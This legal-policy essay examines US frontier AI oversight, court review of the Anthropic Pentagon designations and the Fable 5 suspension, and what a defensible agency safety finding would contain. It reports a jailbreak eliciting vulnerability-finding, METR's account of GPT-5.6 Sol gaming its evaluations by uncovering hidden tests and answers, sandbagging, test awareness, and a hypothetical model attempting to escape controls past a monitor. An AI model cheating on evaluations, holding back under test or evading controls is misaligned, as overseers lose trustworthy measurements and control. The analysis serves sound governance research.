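US policy on frontier AI began in July 2023, when seven AI companies voluntarily agreed with the White House to have their models tested before release. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order did not make release depend on the results, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. If a company breaks either agreement, there is no agency decision for a court to set aside.

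Several states have passed binding laws, but these regulate what developers must tell the state or the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. No official has to read that report and decide whether the model is safe enough. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

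New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's first version would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Even the first version would not have produced a written finding of safety. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and a court would have considered the question only if the attorney general sued. The court would then have decided whether the developer had broken the law, instead of reviewing an agency's explanation. Registration in New York puts a developer on a list, and an auditor's report under the Illinois approach is an outside opinion on the developer. A court can review how a state enforces these duties, but that is much narrower than reviewing a decision to approve a model.

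In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that comes closer to requiring a licence. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they comply with it. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and other material on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for violating the ban.

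The bill requires developers to take part in the programme in order to release a model, but it sets no level of safety that the model must reach. If the department's tests showed that a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, a developer that had supplied everything the department asked for could apparently still release it. A court might have to decide whether the developer had complied, but it would have no safety finding to review, such as the finding of adequate protection in nuclear licensing. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and any approval standard would have to come through that process.

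### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to take a frontier model off the market for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June at 5.21 pm it received an export-control directive, which it described that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

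The letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic had to infer the reason, and believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Amazon researchers had reported a technique that got Fable 5 to find certain software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other models could do the same. Under ordinary APA review, the government would have had to address that objection, since restricting one model does little good if attackers can use another.

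Ordinary judicial review of the directive was probably unavailable. The Commerce Department administered the controls, most likely under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts such decisions from nearly all of the APA, including the duty to explain a refusal and the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Anthropic could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's statutory authority, but *NRC v. Texas* shows that the second argument is now very narrow when Congress has limited review. Although the directive was binding, a court could have done very little about its lack of reasons.

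Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, on a fix. The fix left the model unchanged and added a separate AI system that detects requests using the reported technique and passes them to an older model. Anthropic says this blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of test cases. The department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to vetted US organisations.

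Lifting the controls was probably the closest the US government had come to approving a frontier model for release. But the headline of *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says the department "never explained" them. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the department judged the new safeguard good enough, accepted that the original danger was small, or had some other reason.

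### The two designations of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic produced two written determinations that courts could review, although both concerned the company as a supplier, not Claude's safety for the public. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

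Hegseth signed formal determinations on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
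| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Sections 3252 and 4713 both required the Secretary to find that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. Under section 3252, he also had to tell congressional committees which measures he had considered and why they were inadequate. Under section 4713, he also found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. A company notified of such an exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic (2026) told that court that it received the notice on 4 March but did not see the determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

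### A four-page memorandum

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the San Francisco case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She called the record "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished it on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

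Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the record contained no explanation of how it could. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the sabotage. By the end, Lin wrote, the only concern specific to Anthropic was whether the Pentagon could "trust" it after its public criticism.

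Some of the government's other arguments had the same fault as the SEC's in *Chenery*. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon's ordinary contracting powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but Michael's memorandum had not mentioned subcontractors. They also relied on a leaked message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the Pentagon, but the press published it on 4 March, a day after the determination.

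The record contained only the statutory phrase on less intrusive measures. Hegseth repeated it in six identical letters to congressional committees without naming any alternative. Lin inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without going through the reasoning. An obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with the changeover.

The government asked for the "most deferential" review, arguing that it was making predictions within its special expertise. Its wording was close to O'Connor's in *Baltimore Gas*. Lin answered that even the greatest deference could not make up for a record that contained no reason to suspect sabotage. Sentelle had reasoned in much the same way about fires in spent fuel pools, finding that the NRC had made no estimate to which he could defer.

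Lin also considered evidence outside the record, which the D.C. Circuit had declined to do when opponents of Diablo Canyon wanted to use transcripts of the NRC's private meetings. She thought the record already contained strong signs that the stated reasons were a pretext, so she admitted an email Michael had sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" on a new contract. She said her conclusion did not depend on the email.

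Lin vacated the designation and refused to leave it in force while the Pentagon reconsidered. An earlier injunction had suspended it for more than five months, and the government had not shown any resulting harm. She also held that Hegseth's post barring contractors from all business with Anthropic was a reviewable order, because it was final in its terms and took effect at once. On that reasoning, an official cannot avoid review by announcing a decision on social media instead of issuing a formal order. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

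Lin also held that the NRC and several other agencies had unlawfully carried out the President's directive, which she found to be retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 28 February the NRC had refused a request to authorise a Claude model, saying that its use was "strictly prohibited". The case is a poor guide to ordinary technical disputes, because an agency that spent months testing a model before deciding would not face the same suspicion of retaliation, even if its explanation had gaps.

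### Why the D.C. Circuit accepted the other designation

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation under section 4713. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

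Judge Katsas wrote the September decision, and Judge Rao joined it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of section 4713 when it trains the model not to do certain tasks. The Pentagon did not have to show a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

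Judge Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. This disagreement about wording largely decided the case. The Pentagon's explanation was very weak if it had to show a likely saboteur, but not if it had to show only that Anthropic builds limits into Claude, which the company had already said publicly.

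The majority's treatment of alternatives is harder to reconcile with the contemporaneous-reasons rule. It accepted that the Secretary could make a "clean break" and avoid a slow, expensive review of each system that used Claude. That is a sensible reason if the Secretary gave it when he acted. But Lin had found no discussion of less intrusive measures in the record before her. If the papers for the second designation also lacked that discussion, the majority supplied an explanation that the Pentagon should have written.

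The two courts also differed on whether procedural mistakes mattered. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the majority as finding the mistakes harmless because hearing the company first "would not have affected" the decision. In San Francisco the government had likewise stressed that Hegseth was committed to his course, but Lin replied that he might have changed his mind if he had known more. Her approach suits a duty to hear the other side better, because otherwise an official could escape the duty by showing that he had never intended to listen.

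On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court does so, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

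## What a reviewable written finding on a frontier AI model would contain

Some policy writers want the US government to approve frontier models before developers train or release them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a scheme would be constitutional and could be modeled on the NRC or on the agencies that certify aircraft and approve drugs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual route in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually wait for approval. Either way, the agency would have to defend its written findings in court, and the nuclear cases give a fairly good idea of what those findings would need to contain.

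### The question and the threshold

A court could not check a finding that a model is "safe", because the word is too vague. The NRC never defined "adequate protection", and the D.C. Circuit accepted that in 1989, but the NRC also had decades of detailed regulations on pumps, pipes and evacuation plans. A new AI agency would have nothing similar. Congress or the agency would therefore have to specify the harm, how likely that harm is allowed to be, and which uses of the model the finding covers. The two Anthropic designations show how much the wording matters, since much the same dispute produced opposite results under two statutes.

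Developers' own documents can be just as vague. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For frontier AI, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), the aim is to show that the likelihood of a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

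A limit on computing power can at most determine which developers need to apply, and cannot replace a safety threshold. It may be a poor guide even for that purpose, because *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that ever larger initial training runs are no longer the main source of new abilities.

Congress would also have to decide when the agency makes its finding. In the Fermi case, the Supreme Court let the AEC make a more limited safety finding before construction than before operation. An agency approving a training run would know even less, because nobody can test a model before it exists. It could reasonably make a finding about the security of the developer's computers before training and leave any finding about the model's abilities until release. By then the developer may have spent heavily on training, so Congress should expressly bar the agency from counting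 that spending in the model's favour, as Justice Douglas feared the AEC would do with the Fermi 1 reactor.

### The record and the evidence

Under *Overton Park* and *Chenery*, the agency needs to close its record on the day it decides. The record should identify the exact version of the model. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and one it described as "railfree". Results for one version may not hold for the other. The agency should also keep the logs of the test runs, so that anyone who disagrees with the scoring can redo it.

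A long record does not make up for a weak explanation. The record in *Baltimore Gas* included more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony and 1,200 pages of oral hearings, yet O'Connor relied mainly on the NRC's short published explanation. In a footnote, she acknowledged the value of an environmental study that readers can follow without looking up many other documents, though she did not strike down the rule for lacking one. An AI agency would be wise to state its main doubts in the finding itself.

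The finding should then describe what each piece of evidence can and cannot show. The D.C. Circuit rejected the AEC's first table on nuclear waste because Pittman had offered assurances with no studies behind them. Good tests can also mislead if the agency claims more than the tests measured. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably as stealthy as the best humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the same claim about real use, which is the claim a regulator would care about.

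The reviewers also questioned DeepMind's premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. If an agency adopted the safety case without checking this premise, it could lose in court for much the same reason as in *Chemical Manufacturers*, where the EPA's model did not fit the chemical.

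### Doubts, dissents and alternatives

Disclosing uncertainty can help an agency in court. In his 1982 dissent in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Wilkey wrote that judges should defer more to an agency's prediction when the agency presents it as a judgment about risk, "with underlying uncertainties and assumptions fully exposed". He thought they should examine a prediction as closely as any other claim of fact if the agency presents it as hard fact and hides the assumptions behind it.

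The agency must also explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable, usually by showing that its estimate could be wrong by a large factor without changing its conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, though the attempt could improve the argument. Sentelle's 2016 ruling suggests that a court would accept a discussion in words when nobody can calculate a probability. His 2012 ruling on fuel fires would still require the agency to consider how bad the harm could be as well as how likely it is.

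*Ohio v. EPA* shows the danger of leaving a serious objection unanswered, and some of the best-informed objections may come from the agency's own staff. In *Beyond Nuclear*, the challengers used staff documents from 2014 about ageing reactors, and the NRC could answer by pointing to later research. A court may never see such documents in an AI case, since judges normally do not look at an agency's private deliberations. Congress could require the agency to publish any formal staff dissent with its answer. The usual objection, that people write less frankly if they expect their words to appear in a lawsuit, applies to everyday emails but much less to a dissent that an engineer has chosen to file.

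The finding should also cover the obvious alternatives to release, such as a delay for better tests or a release to fewer users. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. of United States, Inc. v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the highway agency on this point, though Rehnquist added that the agency could keep its decision if it gave a rational explanation. Under the Midland case, however, an agency need not study every idea that an opponent mentions in passing.

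Finally, the agency should state what would end the approval. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes them as documents that engineers keep up to date until they decommission the system. DeepMind had not explained what behaviour would show that its safety case no longer held. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues considered this a basic problem, because the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to build many of them.

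Since *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts will rarely order an agency to act on new evidence. If an approval ends automatically after a specified event, opponents do not have to persuade the agency to reopen it. The event must be specific enough for people to recognise when it has happened. When the NRC changed its prediction for a waste repository from a date to "when necessary", nobody could show that it had missed the deadline.

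### METR's three figures

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good test of these requirements. METR measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In some tasks it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

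| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the runs with cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

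### Two drafts for an invented model

Suppose Congress has created an AI safety agency and a company wants to release a model called Larch. The scenario is invented, but Larch's time-horizon results are the ones METR obtained for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The law allows a release only if the agency finds reasonable assurance that the model will not cause severe harm by acting on its own. Under the agency's rule, a model with a horizon below 160 hours, about a month's work, meets this standard. A model above that level needs controls that keep the chance of severe harm during the approved release below one in 1,000.

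Draft one:

> The evaluator measured Larch's time horizon at 11.3 hours, far below our threshold of 160 hours. We therefore find reasonable assurance that Larch will not cause severe harm by acting on its own. We have considered all comments.

Draft two:

> The evaluator gave three estimates of Larch's time horizon and considers none of them robust, and we agree. We cannot rely on 11.3 hours, because some of the runs counted as failures involved skilful cheating, and Larch could use the same skills outside a test. We cannot rely on 270 hours, because finding a hidden answer does not show that Larch could have done the work without it. The 71-hour estimate has no data for several important long tasks, and its confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Since we cannot show that Larch is below the 160-hour threshold, we assume that it is above it. Larch will therefore run only on the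 company's computers, under controls that prevent it from copying itself or opening outside connections. We told Larch to break these controls 600 times and it never succeeded, which suggests a success rate below 0.5 per cent. But Larch seemed to recognise some of the tests and may have held back, so we gave three security specialists the same access, and they also failed. A separate monitor missed 12 of the 200 escapes we staged, or 6 per cent. If the controls and the monitor fail independently, no more than about 3 attempts in 10,000 would get past both. In the company's trials, Larch tried to break a control about 3 times in every 100,000 sessions. We approve 10,000 sessions, in which we would expect 0.3 attempts and a chance of escape of about one in 11,000. We assume that any escape would cause severe harm, although most probably would not. Two of our staff would have waited eight weeks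 for repaired tests. Those tests would tell us more about Larch's ability, but we already assume that it is above the threshold. We refuse the company's request for a million sessions, because the chance of an escape would be about one in 110. This approval ends after 90 days, on the third recorded attempt to break a control, or when the company changes the model or gives it new tools.

Both drafts need what White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, called a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Under his four grounds for striking down a decision, they would probably fare as follows:

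| Ground | Draft one | Draft two |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on factors Congress did not intend | Passes | Passes |
| Ignored an important aspect of the problem | Fails, because the agency does not mention cheating or the other two estimates | Probably passes |
| Gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence | Fails, because the agency treats as a measurement a figure that the evaluator would not rely on | Probably passes |
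| Reached an implausible result | Probably passes | Passes |

Draft one could still reach the right result. METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level, and the same reasoning might work for Larch. Under *Chenery*, though, the agency's lawyers could not defend the draft in court by citing the other test scores and the long-term trend. White noted that judges can uphold an unclear decision if they can reasonably follow the agency's thinking, and a generous judge might assume that the agency had adopted the evaluator's standard method. But that assumption would not explain why the agency trusted the result when the evaluator did not.

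The agency wins on draft two largely because it stops trying to prove that Larch is below the threshold, and instead assumes the worse case and relies on the controls. It also overestimates the harm by treating every escape as a disaster, much as the NRC made what Strauss described to the Supreme Court as a "very pessimistic assumption" about radioactive gas. The argument is stronger in draft two than it was for the NRC, because the AI agency overestimates the same harm it is trying to limit.

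The rule for ending the approval comes from the same arithmetic. With three attempts, the chance of an escape would be about 9 in 10,000, just under the legal limit. With four, it would be 12 in 10,000, which is over the limit.

A good opponent would challenge the assumptions behind the numbers. The controls and the monitor may not fail independently, since a model clever enough to defeat one might also deceive the other. Larch may try to escape more often with real customers than in the company's trials. The answer to the dissenting staff is also weaker than it looks, because repaired tests might show Larch is far above 160 hours and so more likely to break the controls. A court would probably uphold draft two despite these objections, provided nobody had raised them clearly during the comment period. If someone had, the agency would need to answer them in the finding.

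### Whether AI tests offer a comparable margin

The NRC's average margin in *Beyond Nuclear* was a factor of about 120, or 24 to 30 with the extra risks included. The corresponding factor in draft two is 11, but it is based on invented numbers.

One real AI evaluation, METR's earlier assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, comes closer. It put the model's time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement with respect to two named dangers, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model spreads copies of itself outside human control. If Larch's 160-hour threshold applied, the top of that range would be about 1/27 of the threshold. Of the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most favourable has a range whose top would be a quarter of the threshold, and the other two would leave no margin.

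The factor of 27 is less reassuring than the NRC's. It depends on a threshold invented for this example, and a threshold of 80 hours would halve the factor. The NRC also compared estimates of harm, whereas a time horizon measures ability, and no accepted formula converts hours of work into a chance of harm. A margin can disappear quickly when an agency uses it to approve later models. If time horizons doubled every six months, a factor of 27 would last less than two and a half years.

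Showing through testing alone that a failure is very rare takes many trials. If a model behaves safely in every one of *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so the 600 trials in draft two give a limit of 0.5 per cent. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the agency would need about three million trials without a failure. The NRC instead tests individual parts, such as pumps and valves, and calculates how often several would fail together. Nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts that can be tested this way, so an agency would have to rely more on separate safeguards around the model.

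Courts' deference to agencies at the frontiers of science would protect some guesses. An agency regulating AI that disclosed its doubts, estimated the harm and used the guess for a limited purpose, as the NRC did in *Baltimore Gas*, could probably win in court even if many experts disagreed with its number. It would have a weaker claim to deference if it had presented the guess as a measurement, as in draft one.

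The comparison with buried waste also has limits, because testers can often repair a faulty coding task in weeks. Wilkey cited a D.C. Circuit decision saying that judges examine an agency's methods more strictly when the agency could easily have found the facts by ordinary technical means. An agency that relied on a broken test because it did not want to wait for a repair would be in a much worse position than one facing a question that no test could answer.

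### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, a model may behave differently when it is being inspected. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues complained that DeepMind had not ruled out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "sandbagging", or deliberately performing worse than it could. If a model holds back in every test, more trials will make the estimate of its ability more precise but still wrong. In draft two, the agency therefore used human specialists as well.

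GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous behaviour, such as a systematic search for power. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it would be awkward in a written finding. If an agency approved one model because it cheated openly and the next because it did not, a judge would reasonably ask what result would have led to a refusal. The agency should therefore specify which results would lead it to refuse approval before it sees them.

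METR also says that the usual pre-release tests cannot settle the matter, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. A court has no better way to find out what the model would do, but it can check that the agency disclosed the problem and did not treat a clean test as proof of good behaviour.

### Models replaced before judgment

The litigation over Table S-3 lasted nine years and ended with the same table in force, while an AI model might be in use for a few months. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers already update models almost weekly. It argues that "the model" is therefore a poor unit to regulate, and that regulating the company and its general practices would be easier.

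Replacing the model also creates a legal problem, because federal courts decide only live disputes. If the company withdraws Larch before the hearing, the judges may dismiss the case as moot. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to be decided and are likely to recur between the same parties. That exception might apply if the company regularly released similar models, but opponents could not count on it.

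The agency could avoid much of this by settling common questions in a rule, as the NRC did for nuclear waste. The rule could specify how evaluators must treat cheating and what evidence the agency needs when a model recognises that it is being tested. A court could review the rule once, and its decision would also apply to later models. Findings on individual models would then be short. But a general rule can go out of date, and *Beyond Nuclear* shows how much an opponent may have to prove to avoid having one applied. The rule should therefore expire after perhaps two years unless the agency explains why it still fits current models.

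### Who may sue, and what they may see

If Congress copied the law on reactors, only the developer and people the agency had admitted to a hearing could challenge an approval. A developer that won approval would have no reason to sue, so courts would mostly hear complaints that the agency had been too strict. Over time, officials might learn that only refusals need careful explanation.

Congress could let anyone harmed by a decision sue, as the APA generally does, but a competitor could then use a lawsuit to delay a rival's product. The Constitution would still require each challenger to show a concrete injury. People who live near a reactor can do that fairly easily. Someone who fears misuse of an AI model can't rely on living nearby, and would struggle to show that the harm is likely to reach them in particular. Hospitals and electricity companies might have a better claim if the model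 could attack their computers. Broad access makes more sense for general rules, where one case can settle a question for many models. For individual approvals, Congress could limit the right to sue to a smaller group, such as state attorneys general and operators of important infrastructure, though they too would have to show an injury.

Secrecy is harder to avoid than in most nuclear cases. A detailed account of how a model broke its controls might help others break them, and developers have trade secrets to protect. In the Diablo Canyon case, the judges read the secret study without an independent expert. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a developer should at least say that it is withholding evidence, explain what part the evidence plays in its argument, and where possible give trusted reviewers controlled access. A court could appoint such a reviewer, or let the challengers'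 cleared experts see the material. This would take time and increase the risk of a leak, but the judges could then ask an expert whether a technical omission mattered.

### Deadlines and outside assessors

The clearest argument against court review is that it would slow approval too much. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months of full-time work, spread over six people and three months, on one round of comments on one safety case about one type of harm. A real agency would need to consider several types of harm, perhaps over several rounds. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* predicts that an AI approval scheme would be more flexible than the older ones. That may be true of the first schemes, which would have few applications and no precedents, but the research on rulemaking suggests that officials write longer documents and take more time once they expect a lawsuit.

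Congress could set a deadline of, say, ninety days, but it would then have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would protect the developer from delay but leave the court no finding to review. Automatic refusal would let the agency block a model by doing nothing. It may be better to let the developer ask a court to order a decision, which the APA already allows when an agency has unreasonably delayed. The agency would still have to explain its decision.

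Under the D.C. Circuit's 2004 telecommunications ruling, the agency may use the developer's facts and arguments but must make the decision itself. It could meet that requirement by saying which parts of the developer's safety case it accepts, which it rejects, and why. Relying on the safety case could save time, since the developer knows its system best, but the people who write a safety case want it to succeed. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues deliberately started from the opposite position and tried to show that the model was not safe to use. They also argue that product tests are not enough without evidence about how the company works.

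Private auditors offer more independence, though how much depends on their contract. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An agency relying on such a report would need to know whether the developer had removed anything. A statute could require auditors to send the agency their full report before the developer sees it. Some developers might then give auditors less access, unless the law also required developers to provide it.

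### Suspension while the agency reconsiders

If a court finds the explanation inadequate, it must decide whether people can keep using the model while the agency tries again. Suspending the model gives the agency a reason to hurry, as the NRC's two-year licensing halt showed, and protects the public if the model is dangerous. But it also disrupts everyone who depends on the model, even if the agency only forgot to answer a comment. Under the Allied-Signal test, judges might suspend Larch if the agency had issued draft one, because nothing in it supports the conclusion that Larch is safe, but leave it running if the agency had issued draft two and omitted only an answer about independence.

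A court order that limits an approval without cancelling it would suit AI better than reactors, because a reactor is usually either running or shut down. For an AI model, the court could leave the approval in force for existing customers but stop the company from adding new ones or giving the model new tools. The statute would need to authorise this clearly, since judges who rewrite the conditions themselves would be doing the agency's job.

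None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. A court that cancels the approval cannot recover the copies, so any useful review of these models would have to come before release. Congress could delay the start of each approval by thirty days to give opponents time to ask a court to block it. That would hold up every safe model by a month to catch an occasional bad decision. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm the model could do, which the agency should already have assessed in its finding.
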